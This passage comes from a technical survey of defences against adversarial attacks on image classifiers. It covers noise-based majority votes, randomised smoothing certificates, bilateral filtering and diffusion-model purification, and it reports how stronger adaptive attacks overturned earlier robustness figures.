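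The detector's accuracy depends heavily on the attack. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 network and a square of 7 by 7 pixels, it classified 96% of inputs correctly for saliency-map attacks, 90% for DeepFool, 76% for PGD and 62.5% for the basic iterative method. The last two attacks can make a network very confident in the wrong class, which keeps the entropy low. Across all the networks and square sizes tested, accuracy ranged from 51% to 96.5%. Guessing would give 50%, since half of the inputs were clean. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the threshold that worked best for each attack.

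The detector performed worse with less accurate networks because they are also uncertain about clean images. With a ResNet-18 that had 80.8% accuracy instead of 96%, the detector's result for DeepFool fell from 90% to 73.5%.

The paper compares the detector's result of 76% under PGD attack with about 47% for adversarial training. The first figure includes correct decisions on clean images and comes from an attack that was not designed to evade the detector, so the comparison is weak evidence of which defence is stronger. The paper does not test an adaptive attack, although an attacker could add the entropy score to the PGD loss, as with the density scores.

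## Majority votes over noisy copies of an input

A majority vote over noisy copies, unlike correction by a second attack, needs no detector if the noise is weak enough for clean images to keep their class. Cao and Gong's defence, region-based classification, draws 1,000 random points from a cube around the input, labels each with an ordinary network and returns the most common label. The cube contains every valid image whose pixel values all lie within r of the input's.

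If the cube is too small, it may not reach the true class's region from an attacked image. If it is too large, a clean image's cube may extend into the regions of wrong classes. Cao and Gong choose r as follows:

1. Measure the accuracy of the network alone on 5,000 held-out clean images.
2. Start at r = 0 and increase r in steps of 0.01, measuring the accuracy of the vote each time.
3. Stop when the vote becomes less accurate than the network alone, and use the last value before that.

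This procedure gave r = 0.3 on MNIST and 0.02 on CIFAR-10. It needs no attacked images, so the defender doesn't have to guess which attack to expect. On the test images, the vote had the same accuracy as the network alone, 99.4% on MNIST and 90.1% on CIFAR-10.

### How attacks fare against the cube vote

Cao and Gong attacked 100 correctly classified test images from each dataset. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still succeeded against the vote. Against the network alone, nearly all attack methods succeeded every time. The exception was the targeted fast gradient sign method, which succeeded 38% of the time on MNIST and 72% on CIFAR-10.

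| Attack | MNIST, targeted | MNIST, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-10, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 0.2% | 19% | 2.6% | 16% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 0.1% | 12% | 2.7% | 17% |
| DeepFool | – | 34% | – | 20% |
| Basic iterative | 0.1% | 18% | 29% | 85% |
| Fast gradient sign | 11% | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| Saliency map | 53% | 98% | 78% | 100% |

The targeted columns overstate how well the vote works. A targeted attack succeeds only if the vote returns the attacker's chosen class, so a vote for any other wrong class counts as a failed attack. In the untargeted columns, every attack except DeepFool gets nine attempts per image, one for each wrong class, and needs only one success. DeepFool makes a single attempt and succeeds with any wrong class. Its results therefore come closest to measuring how often the vote restores the correct class. The vote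 did so for 66% of DeepFool's images on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10.

A slightly curved boundary can explain this recovery, though a flat one cannot. A typical copy drawn from the CIFAR-10 cube lies about 0.64 from the input in L2 distance. With the usual 2% overshoot, a DeepFool image would lie about 0.003 past the boundary. By the earlier approximation for curved boundaries, the true class wins the vote if the radius of curvature is below about 65.

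Attacks that needed larger perturbations to fool the network alone were usually better at fooling the vote. Cao and Gong suggest that the images these attacks produce lie further from the boundary. To test this, they raised the confidence margin κ of the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, still aiming it at the network alone because a vote has no gradient. On MNIST, the attack fooled the vote every time at a κ of about 20, with perturbations 70% larger than at κ = 0. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations had to be twice as large to fool the vote every time.

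An attacker can do better by using the smallest κ that works for each image. On CIFAR-10, this attack always succeeded with an average perturbation length of 0.26, compared with 0.18 against the network alone. That is about a seventh of the 1.74 that many PGD experiments allow. The vote therefore defeats attacks that stop at the boundary, but an attacker can overcome it with perturbations far smaller than the usual limit.

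Cao and Gong also tried lengthening a finished perturbation in a straight line. This succeeded less often, at most 64% of the time on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10, because many images passed through the target class's region into another. Some of the altered MNIST digits no longer looked like their original class, so the true success rate on MNIST is somewhat lower.

### A radius within which the vote cannot change

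In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved a robustness guarantee for voting with Gaussian noise. Cao and Gong had not proved one for their vote. The newer method, randomised smoothing, turns any base classifier f into a new classifier g. For an input x, g returns the class that f is most likely to assign to x + η, where η is Gaussian noise of size s.

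Suppose the most common class has a share of at least p_A among the noisy copies, and no other class has more than p_B. Then g returns the same class for every input within an L2 distance of

R = (s/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)],

where Φ⁻¹ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. For example, let the noise size be 0.25, the top class's share 0.9 and the share of all other classes together 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32. If the remaining 10% is spread so thinly that no class has more than 2%, the radius grows to about 0.42.

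The proof looks for the worst base classifier that fits the known shares. In the case of two classes, it runs as follows:

1. The attacker moves the input by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it and keeps its shape.
2. The defender knows only that the top class had 90% of the original cloud. The other class's 10% could be anywhere.
3. The further a point lies in the direction of δ, the more likely the moved cloud is to reach it, compared with the original cloud. The top class therefore loses most if the other class occupies everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ.
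4. With that boundary, the top class's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/s), where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ. It reaches one half when ‖δ‖ equals sΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is R.

In the example, the top class's share can fall no lower than the following values.

| Length of the perturbation | Smallest possible share of the top class |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 68% |
| 0.32 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 37% |

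The argument requires no assumption about the shape of the real decision regions. It also applies to every attack within the radius, including adaptive ones, because it covers all perturbations of that size or smaller, not just those a particular algorithm finds.

With two classes, the radius equals Ford and colleagues' estimate of the distance to the nearest error, an estimate that assumed a flat boundary. For the smoothed classifier, the radius is a lower bound on that distance, whatever the shape of the boundary.

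Cohen and colleagues prove that if f has two classes and a flat boundary, the smoothed classifier g makes the same predictions as f, and R is the exact distance to the boundary. Smoothing can make a classifier more robust only where the boundary curves or the regions are narrow, because those are the places where the vote can differ from f's prediction.

The vote can also be much more robust than its certificate. Take the earlier example of a wrong class that occupies a flat slab, with the true class on both sides, and let the noise size equal the slab's width. At the centre of the slab, 62% of the copies have the true class, which gives a certified radius of only 0.3s. Yet the vote returns the true class everywhere, because the wrong class's share is largest at the centre and is only 38% there. Cohen and colleagues use a similar slab to show that the certified radius can be close to zero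 when the true radius is infinite. They also prove that R is the largest radius that can be certified from the class shares alone.

### Sampling and the right to abstain

Nobody can calculate exactly what share of an input's noisy copies a neural network would assign to each class, so the defender estimates the shares from a random sample of copies. To make a prediction, the procedure of Cohen and colleagues counts the labels in the sample and compares the two most common classes. It abstains if a fair coin could plausibly have produced such an uneven split between them, and otherwise returns the most common class.

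The defender sets the acceptable probability of returning a class other than the vote's true winner. If that probability is 0.1% and two classes split 100 copies between them, the classifier answers at 67 to 33 but abstains at 66 to 34.

Calculating a radius takes more work:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as a guess.
2. Classify 100,000 new copies and count how many have that class.
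3. Calculate a lower bound on the class's true share that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the class and the radius sΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise, abstain.

Step 2 uses new copies because a class chosen for its high count in one sample would tend to have an inflated share in that sample. The bound shortens the certified radius slightly. If 90% of the copies agree in the example above, the radius is still about 0.32 with 100,000 copies, but it is 0.28 with 1,000.

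Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet, while a prediction from 100 copies took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet. With noise of 0.25, the ImageNet procedure abstained on 12% of clean images when it used 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Most of the images it abstained on with 100 copies were ones the vote would have got wrong anyway. Using 10,000 copies instead of 100 raised the share of correct answers only from 65% to 69%.

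An attacker can also try to make the procedure abstain. A perturbation slightly shorter than R may bring the two leading classes so close to a tie that the procedure usually abstains, leaving the user without an answer even though the true class still leads.

### What the certificate covers

Suppose the vote on an original image gives the true class with a radius of 0.32. Noise is then guaranteed to correct any attack that changes the image by less than 0.32, because more than half of the noisy copies will still be assigned the true class. This guarantee depends on the vote on the original image, which the defender of a live system never sees.

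If the defender certifies the attacked image instead, the radius shows only that nearby inputs get the same class, which can be wrong. Suppose the vote's boundary is flat and 0.32 from the original image, and an attacker moves the image by 1.74. The attacked image then lies 1.42 past the boundary, more than five times the noise size, and nearly all its noisy copies get the wrong class. If 100,000 copies agreed, the procedure would certify the wrong class with a radius of about 0.95, three times the original image's.

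Attackers can even try to make a smoothed classifier certify the wrong class within a large radius of the attacked image. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack by the size of this radius. A large certified radius therefore does not show that an input is clean.

### Training on noise and its cost

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the vote is useful only if the base classifier classifies noisy images correctly. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 14, so the noisy copies differ greatly from the clean images on which networks usually train. An ordinary network may misclassify most of them, and the vote then fails even without an attack.

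Cohen and colleagues therefore add fresh Gaussian noise to the training images, using the same amount as in the vote. Training with a different amount lowered the certified accuracy, and too little noise appeared to do more harm than too much. The alternative is to put a denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier, which the next section covers for diffusion models.

The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with a 110-layer residual network. Each entry is the percentage of test images for which the procedure returned the true class with at least the given radius. The first column is therefore the accuracy on clean images.

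| Noise size | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.0 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 22% | 14% |

Stronger noise allows larger radii but makes the vote wrong on more clean images. The zeros come from the limited number of samples, because even if all 100,000 copies agree, the procedure can't certify a radius larger than about 3.8 times the noise size.

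These radii are small compared with the usual L2 budget of 1.74 on CIFAR-10. At a radius of 1.5, the best of the four classifiers certifies only 14% of images. On ImageNet, training with noise of 0.25 gave 67% accuracy on clean images and 49% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5. With noise of 1.0, those figures fell to 44% and 38%, but 12% of images were still certified at a radius of 3, which is about the L2 size of changing every value in a 224 by 224 image by 2/255.

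Cao and Gong kept their clean accuracy by using far weaker noise, but their choice of r leaves almost no room for a guarantee. Noise drawn from their CIFAR-10 cube has a standard deviation of about 0.012 per pixel value. With Gaussian noise of that size, even if all 100,000 copies received the same label, the certified radius would be only 0.044, less than a quarter of the average targeted Carlini-Wagner perturbation in their tests.

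Larger images tolerate more noise because neighbouring pixels carry much of the same information. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a construction that doubles an image's width, height and noise level, and has the classifier first average each block of four pixels. Averaging brings the noise back to its original level, so the class shares are the same as for the small image while the certified radius is twice as large. But the large image has four times as many values, so a perturbation that changes each of them by a fixed amount is also twice as long, and the construction gives no extra protection against it.

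### Does certification need exponentially many samples?

Sutton and colleagues object to defences and certificates based on random noise. They conclude from their bound for flat boundaries that an algorithm would need a number of samples exponential in the dimension to find even one error, and therefore to detect or defend against an attack reliably.

The argument applies to searching for the original network's errors. Even if the network classifies 100,000 noisy copies of an image correctly, there may still be an adversarial example very close to the image. Cohen and colleagues explain that randomised smoothing uses the network's robustness to noise to create a new classifier that is robust to attacks. This doesn't require looking for that example. An isolated error near the image can fool the original network, but it hardly changes the share of noisy copies assigned to each class, which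 decides the vote. A sample without errors helps the defender, because a higher share for the true class gives a larger certified radius.

The number of copies needed to certify a radius depends on the ratio of the radius to the noise size. With noise of 0.25, certifying a radius of 0.5, twice the noise size, with 99.9% confidence takes about 300 copies that all agree. A radius of four times the noise size takes about 220,000 copies, and five times takes about 24 million. The number of copies grows exponentially with the square of this ratio but does not grow with the input's dimension, so it is the same for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

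The dimension matters again if the total length of the noise stays fixed, as in the bound of Sutton and colleagues. If noise on a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture had the same total length as noise of 0.25 on CIFAR-10, its size per value would be 0.036. A radius of 0.5 would then be 14 times the noise size, and certifying it would take about 10⁴⁵ copies. The objection is correct for such noise, but smoothing fixes the noise size per pixel value instead, so the base classifier has to recognise much noisier pictures.

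Sutton and colleagues also trained networks on noisy images from their two-class CIFAR-10 problems. They drew the noise uniformly from a cube, changing each pixel value by at most 0.1, 0.5 or 1, or from a ball of matching size. Accuracy fell considerably, and the networks remained about as easy to attack as before. This is evidence against noise training as a defence on its own. They switched the noise off after training and classified each image once, without a vote, so the experiment doesn't test smoothing.

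### Later certificates and the combination of noise with filters

Researchers have since enlarged the certified radii. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes work that added adversarial training to smoothing and obtained the best L2 radii of its time. Gaussian noise of equal strength in all directions certifies only a ball, so other groups have used noise whose strength varies by direction to certify regions that extend further in some directions.

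Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, use noise without a vote or a certificate. They consider votes to require too much computation for real-time use. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the image and then applies a bilateral filter several times, both in training and in use. The filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, giving less weight to those that are further away or have a different colour, so it smooths out noise but keeps sharp edges.

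The argument for combining noise with a filter is that, for a fixed volume of misclassified points within the attacker's reach, the worst shape is different for each defence. For noise, it is a ball around the attacked image, because noisy copies are then most likely to stay inside. Noise easily moves an image out of a thin filament. A filter pulls the attacked image back towards natural images, so it fails when a filament of the wrong class reaches close to the original image. To get past both defences, an attacker needs a region that is thick and close to the original.

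The theory explains why the two methods might complement each other, but it can't predict how well they work. It assumes that the wrong class's region extends as little as possible beyond the attacker's reach. In the study's larger models, the noise has a variance of 0.032, which moves a CIFAR-10 image a Euclidean distance of about 10, while the attack budget of 8/255 allows at most 1.74. If the region ended at 1.74, noise alone would move almost every copy out of it.

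The first experiment trained a small network, EfficientNet-B0, on CIFAR-10 with different versions of the method. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under three attacks.

| Version | Clean | PGD-type attack, 8/255 | Noise-averaging attack, 8/255 | L2 attack, 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.3% |
| Filter only | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 11.9% |
| Noise only | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 49.6% |
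| Noise, then filter | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% | 58.5% |
| Filter, then noise | 67.5% | 28.1% | 15.1% | 54.1% |

Adding noise and then applying the filter improved accuracy by more than the sum of their separate gains under both L-infinity attacks, and by slightly less than that sum under the L2 attack. When the attack averaged over the noise, the combined method's accuracy fell from 36.5% to 18.9%, so much of the higher figure is due to using an attack that was not adapted to random noise.

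The order also affects any robustness certificate. If the noise comes first, the filter and the network together form a base classifier, and the theorem of Cohen and colleagues applies to a vote over its outputs. If the filter comes first, the theorem's guarantee covers only changes to the filtered image. A certificate for the original pixels would also need a bound on how far apart the filter can move two nearby images.

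Stalder and colleagues then added the method to adversarially trained networks and tested them with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with perturbations of up to 8/255.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, averaging over noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10, 2,400 epochs | 90.1% | 64.4% | – |
| The same, with noise and filter | 90.5% | 73.1% | 70.9% |
| WRN-82-12 | 93.0% | 71.4% | – |
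| The same, with noise and filter | 90.1% | 74.3% | 73.0% |
| WRN-94-16, previous best | 93.7% | 73.7% | – |

The largest model with noise and filter beat the previous best by 0.6 percentage points under ordinary AutoAttack, with about 35% of the training computation. The previous best adds no noise, so it is fairer to test the new model with the noise-averaging attack, which puts it 0.7 points behind. The new model still beats the network of the same architecture without the method by 1.6 points, despite training on a third as much artificial data.

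The filter may also interfere with the attack's gradients without making the network more robust. To check this, Stalder and colleagues computed attacks on images that had passed through the filter but had no added noise. Their method still raised accuracy by at least 5.5 points at the usual perturbation budget, but its especially large gains against bigger perturbations disappeared. They suspect that misleading gradients had caused those larger gains.

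On Imagenet10, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, adding the filter to the noise made almost no difference to accuracy. Under the noise-averaging attack, accuracy was 36.1% with noise alone and 37.1% with both, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

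## Adding noise and removing it with a generative model

A bilateral filter smooths every picture by the same rule. A generative model is a network trained to produce new images like those in its training data, and it can remove noise by moving a picture towards images that are likely to occur. Purification defences add random noise to an input, remove it with a generative model, and pass the result to an ordinary classifier.

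Removing the noise has two advantages over classifying noisy copies directly. A purifier can use much stronger noise than a vote over noisy copies by an ordinary network, because its classifier receives a denoised picture. The denoiser also moves the picture towards denser data, whereas random noise has no preferred direction. If the wrong class's region contains no natural images, this movement tends to take the picture out of that region, even where the boundary is flat.

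### Noisy steps towards dense data

Srinivasan, Marban and colleagues (2018), in *Robustifying Models Against Adversarial Attacks by Langevin Dynamics*, introduced an early defence of this kind, called MALADE. It moves the input in many small steps of the form

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + a ∇log p(xₖ) + κ,

where p is the density of natural images, a is the step size and κ is Gaussian noise. The gradient ∇log p points in the direction in which the density rises fastest.

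Nobody knows p, but a denoising autoencoder can estimate its gradient. This network, r, receives training images with a little Gaussian noise of size s and learns to return the clean versions. For small s,

r(x) − x ≈ s² ∇log p(x).

Suppose an image has a single pixel, whose natural values follow a bell curve with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. With noise of standard deviation s = 0.02, the best reconstruction of a noisy value of 0.7 is about 0.692, because values nearer 0.5 are more common. Dividing the change of about −0.008 by s² gives about −20, the gradient of log p at 0.7.

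Moving an image towards denser data without regard to class can put it in the wrong class. In one test, plain gradient steps removed the attack from a 6 that the network had labelled "8", but turned the picture into a 5. MALADE therefore uses the gradient of each class's density, p(x|y), and averages these gradients, weighting each class by its probability for the current image. To estimate this average, Srinivasan and colleagues also trained the autoencoder to produce outputs that the classifier assigns to the correct class. Training requires labels, but afterwards the direction of each step, r(x) − x, can be computed without them.

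In theory, this average should make no difference. If the class probabilities are correct and all classes are equally common, then

Σ p(y|x) ∇log p(x|y) = ∇p(x) / p(x) = ∇log p(x),

with the sum running over the classes y, which is the plain gradient again. Yet on MNIST, MALADE was clearly more accurate than plain gradient steps. The gain presumably comes from places where the classifier's probabilities are wrong, which the second training goal teaches the autoencoder to avoid.

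On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, an unprotected network classified none of the images attacked with PGD correctly. With MALADE, it classified 94.2% correctly under PGD and 82.5% under the strongest attack adapted to the defence. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, MALADE raised accuracy under PGD only from 0% to 0.5%.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to remove noise at many different strengths. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used one for a defence called DiffPure. It first turns the attacked image x_a into

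x(t*) = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise of size 1. The number α falls from 1 at time t = 0 to almost zero at t = 1, where only noise remains. The defender chooses the time t* at which to stop.

For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, this makes α about 0.90, so the image keeps 95% of its contrast and receives noise with a standard deviation of 0.32. That figure is for pixel values from −1 to 1, the usual range for diffusion models. On a 0 to 1 scale, with the contrast restored, the standard deviation is about 0.17. This noise moves the image by about 9.4 in L2 distance, while an attack with the usual budget moves it by at most 1.74.

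The reverse process then removes the noise in small steps. For each time t, the model supplies an estimate s(x, t) of the gradient of log p_t, where p_t is the density of natural images with that much noise. A step of length h replaces x with

x + ½βh · x + βh · s(x, t) + √(βh) · z,

where β is the rate at which noise entered at that time and z is fresh Gaussian noise. The second term restores contrast, the third moves the image towards dense data, and the last adds a little new randomness. At t = 0, the classifier receives the result.

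Nie and colleagues justify the method with a theorem about the distributions of clean and attacked images. As the noise grows, the Kullback-Leibler divergence between them falls until the two distributions are identical. This divergence measures how easily one can tell which distribution a set of samples came from.

The theorem doesn't show that the distributions are close at the noise levels DiffPure uses. For a single original and its adversarial example, the divergence between their noisy copies is ‖δ‖²/(2s²), where ‖δ‖ is the length of the perturbation and s is the noise size. With a perturbation of 1.74 and noise of 0.17, the divergence is about 52, so the two sets of copies hardly overlap. The noise is much larger than the attack's change to any one pixel value, but along the line from the original to the adversarial example, the perturbation is ten times the typical shift the noise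 causes.

### Too little noise and too much

In *DensePure*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe what an ideal reverse process returns. If it starts from the input x_a, without adding noise first, it produces an image x with a probability density proportional to

p(x) · exp(−‖x − x_a‖² / (2s²)).

A likely result must therefore resemble natural images and lie close to the input. A larger noise size s gives less weight to closeness to the input.

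A made-up example shows why both too little and too much noise fail. An attacked picture of a cat is at a distance of 1 from a clean cat picture and 3 from a dog picture. The model gives the clean cat picture a density of 1 and the dog picture, which is a more common kind, a density of 10. Since no model is perfect, it also gives the attacked picture a density of 0.001.

| Noise size s | Attacked picture survives | Clean cat | Dog |
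|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 99.6% | 0.4% | almost 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 99.3% | almost 0% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 84.4% | 15.5% |
| 2 | almost 0% | 21.4% | 78.6% |

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, added between 30 and 300 of a diffusion model's 1,000 steps of noise to CIFAR-10 images. As the noise increased, accuracy on clean images kept falling, while accuracy on attacked images rose up to 200 steps and then fell. *DiffAttack* (2023) also found that a moderate amount of noise gave the most robustness.

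Xiao and colleagues also derive how far an attack can move an image before the most probable result changes class. On the straight line from a cat picture to a dog picture at distance D, the limit is

D/2 + (s²/D) · log(p_cat / p_dog).

With equal densities, this limit is half the distance between the pictures, the same margin as for a nearest-neighbour lookup. In the example, if the cat and the dog lie on opposite sides of the attacked picture, D is 4. For s = 1, the limit is then 1.42, so an attack of length 1 fails. For s = 2, the limit is negative, so even the unmodified cat would become a dog.

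The classifier still gives the right answer if an attacked picture of a cat ends up near a picture of a different cat instead of the original. The inputs that return to the true class therefore form a union of regions around many images, which can extend well beyond the region around the original.

### Are classifiers more reliable where data is dense?

Purification succeeds only if the classifier labels the purified images correctly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, argue that classifiers are more reliable in regions of high data density, so the class predicted for a point in such a region near the input is a good substitute for the unknown true class. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute this reliability to the many examples a network has had to learn from in these regions.

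The argument weakens where classes overlap. Suppose cats and dogs differ in one feature, which is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 and a mean of −0.9 for cats and 0.9 for dogs. The combined density is highest at zero, where the two classes are equally likely. Moving a cat at −0.5 towards denser data would bring it closer to the boundary, and a little random noise could then push it over to the dog side.

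To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues add a second force to the reverse process, which raises the classifier's highest class probability and so keeps the image away from the boundary. They also leave out the initial noise. The method reached 73.05% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, compared with 70.64% for DiffPure. But the most probable class for an attacked image is at first the wrong one, so the added force can also strengthen the attack.

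Density alone does not make a classifier reliable either, as the adversarial examples that Athalye and colleagues found among generated MNIST digits show.

### One denoising step with a certificate

In randomised smoothing, a diffusion model can take the place of training the classifier on noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, combined a ready-made diffusion model with a ready-made classifier:

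1. Add Gaussian noise of size s to the input.
2. Find the time t at which (1 − α)/α equals s², and multiply the noisy image by √α, so that it matches what the diffusion model saw in training.
3. Run the model once and take its estimate of the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate, repeat with new noise, and count the classes.

The denoiser and classifier together form the base classifier, so the smoothing certificate applies unchanged.

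Classifiers were more accurate on these one-step estimates than on images from the full reverse process. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the first step has all the available information about the picture, and that later steps can only destroy some of it by adding new noise. According to *DiffSmooth* (2023), the one-step estimate is approximately the average of the images that the full process might return. A full run returns only one of those images, which may belong to the wrong class.

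The table compares certified accuracy with that of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's noise-trained networks and the best of the other earlier methods.

| Dataset and L2 radius | Noise-trained network | Best other method | Diffusion denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 0.5 | 49.0% | 57.0% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet, 1.0 | 37.0% | 44.6% | 54.3% |
| ImageNet, 3.0 | 12.0% | 23.4% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.25 | 61.0% | 74.9% | 76.7% |
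| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 43.0% | 63.4% | 63.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 1.0 | 22.0% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

The gains are largest at small radii. Some come from the classifiers, which were trained on extra data and were more accurate to begin with, at 88.6% on clean ImageNet images and 97.9% on CIFAR-10. Xiao and colleagues later ran the full reverse process several times for each input and took a majority vote, which raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by an average of 7% over existing methods.

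The certified radii are still small compared with the attacks used to test purification. On ImageNet, tests of DiffPure allow each pixel value to change by up to 4/255, which can add up to an L2 distance of about 6.1 in a 224 by 224 image. The only evidence about perturbations of that size comes from attacking the defence.

### Why the first attacks were too weak

Nie and colleagues reported 70.64% accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, 5.4 percentage points more than the best network of the same design adversarially trained without extra data. On ImageNet, accuracy ranged from 40.9% to 44.4% across three networks. Lee and Kim found that the attacks used to obtain such figures relied on poor gradients.

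An adaptive attack must compute how each pixel affects the loss after the whole reverse process. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of every step, which takes too much memory for a long process. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which reconstructs the path by solving a second equation backwards. This takes little memory and is exact in theory, but numerical errors can make the gradient inaccurate.

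Lee and Kim instead removed the same total noise in fewer, larger steps and backpropagated through those steps directly. They attacked with PGD, averaging gradients over 20 random runs. Under this kind of attack, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with adjoint gradients and 46.84% with gradients computed through the larger steps.

Other common attacks had similar problems:

- Many evaluations used an approximation that treats the purifier as if it left the image unchanged. GDMP, a variant of diffusion purification, had 75.59% accuracy under this attack but 24.06% under Lee and Kim's.
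- AutoAttack is not ideal for randomised defences. Even with the better gradients, it left DiffPure at 63.60%.

The better attack also reversed some conclusions about how to design these defenses. GDMP steers the reverse process to keep the result similar to the input, which can also preserve the adversarial perturbation. With one measure of similarity, this steering raised accuracy on clean images from 87.7% to 93.8% but lowered accuracy under attack from 38.4% to 6.9%.

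Nie and colleagues had found that purification improved adversarially trained networks, but in Lee and Kim's tests it made them worse. One such network's accuracy under attack was 69.0% without purification, 58.2% with purification using 100 noising steps and 53.0% with 200.

Lee and Kim also built a stronger purifier. It purifies each image eight times, with little noise at first and more at the end, and combines ten such runs. The purifier reached 55.8% on CIFAR-10, below adversarial training, and 42.2% on ImageNet, above the 39.1% of the best adversarially trained network in the comparison.

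In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found further errors in later attack code. Some programs saved memory by storing only the image after each step and recomputing the rest when needed, but rounding could make the recomputed steps use slightly different times from the original ones. Other programs left out the gradient that passes through a guidance term.

That omission had a large effect on the results for MimicDiffusion, a defence that generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 92%. With the missing gradient restored, only 3% to 4% of the images had all 128 purified copies classified correctly under the attack.

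### One run, ten runs or a vote

A purifier returns a different image each time it runs, so the measured accuracy depends on how many runs the test includes. Suppose an attacked image gets its true class in 85% of runs. A test with one run will probably count it as a success, but the chance that it gets its true class in all of ten runs is only about 20%. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that testing one run understates the risk from attackers who can resubmit the same image.

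Three evaluations of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 give similar results with one run. Lee and Kim measured 46.84%, *ADBM* (2024) 45.83%, and Kassis and colleagues 48.05%. Kassis and colleagues also tested DiffPure over several runs, both by counting an attack as successful if any run failed and by taking a majority vote.

In *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, Liu and Wei (2025) removed the uncertainty altogether by giving the attacker the same random numbers the purifier used. The table shows accuracy under attacks with budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

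| Evaluation | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, AutoAttack | 70.6% | 40.9–44.4% |
| Lee and Kim, one run | 46.8% | 38.7% |
| Liu and Wei, known random numbers | 23.7% | 29.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues, no failure in 10 runs (8 on ImageNet) | 17.2% | 12.1–21.1% |
| Kassis and colleagues, majority vote | 39.5% | 29.7–32.8% |

The rows use different classifiers, and Liu and Wei's ImageNet figure comes from a weaker attack, which treats the purifier as leaving the image unchanged. The rows also cover different situations. The one-run figure applies when an attacker has a single attempt. If the attacker can keep resubmitting the image, the fourth row better reflects the risk, unless the defender uses a vote.

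Liu and Wei define the defence's genuine robustness as its accuracy when the attacker knows its random numbers. But a real defender can keep these numbers secret, which makes attacks harder. Liu and Wei found that perturbations optimised for two different sets of random numbers had a cosine similarity of only 0.08. When they averaged the gradient over many runs, the resulting perturbation had a similarity of just 0.17 with the best one for a particular run. Averaging is meant to produce a perturbation that works on most runs, but it may be much less effective on any given run than one made for that run.

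Voting does little against some attacks. Kassis and colleagues also made smooth changes that affect neighbouring pixels together, limiting them by perceived similarity instead of a maximum change per pixel. These changes reduced DiffPure's accuracy to about 3% on CIFAR-10 and 0% on ImageNet, even with a vote. Purification noise changes each pixel independently, so it masks smooth changes less well than the fine patterns of ordinary attacks.

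### What purification does to an attacked image

Liu and Wei found that purification moved images farther from their originals, whereas Nie and colleagues describe purified images as matching the clean ones. In Liu and Wei's measurements on CIFAR-10, purification increased the average distance between PGD images and their originals from 1.08 to 3.64. A standard measure of visual similarity fell from 0.97 to 0.80.

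The density formula of Xiao and colleagues makes this less surprising. Strong noise erases fine detail, and the model replaces it with plausible detail that differs from the original. Different runs therefore return different pictures. Liu and Wei found that the results of separate runs on one image lay about 3.3 from their common centre.

With the random numbers fixed, purification instead brought similar images closer together. It moved slightly different versions of an image a long way in nearly the same direction, and their distance from their shared centre fell from about 1.0 to 0.24.

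How much of that difference remained closely tracked the accuracy under attack with known random numbers:

| Noising steps (CIFAR-10) | Share of a small random change that remains | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 8.6% |
| 100 | 23% | 23.7% |
| 150 | 20% | 35.3% |

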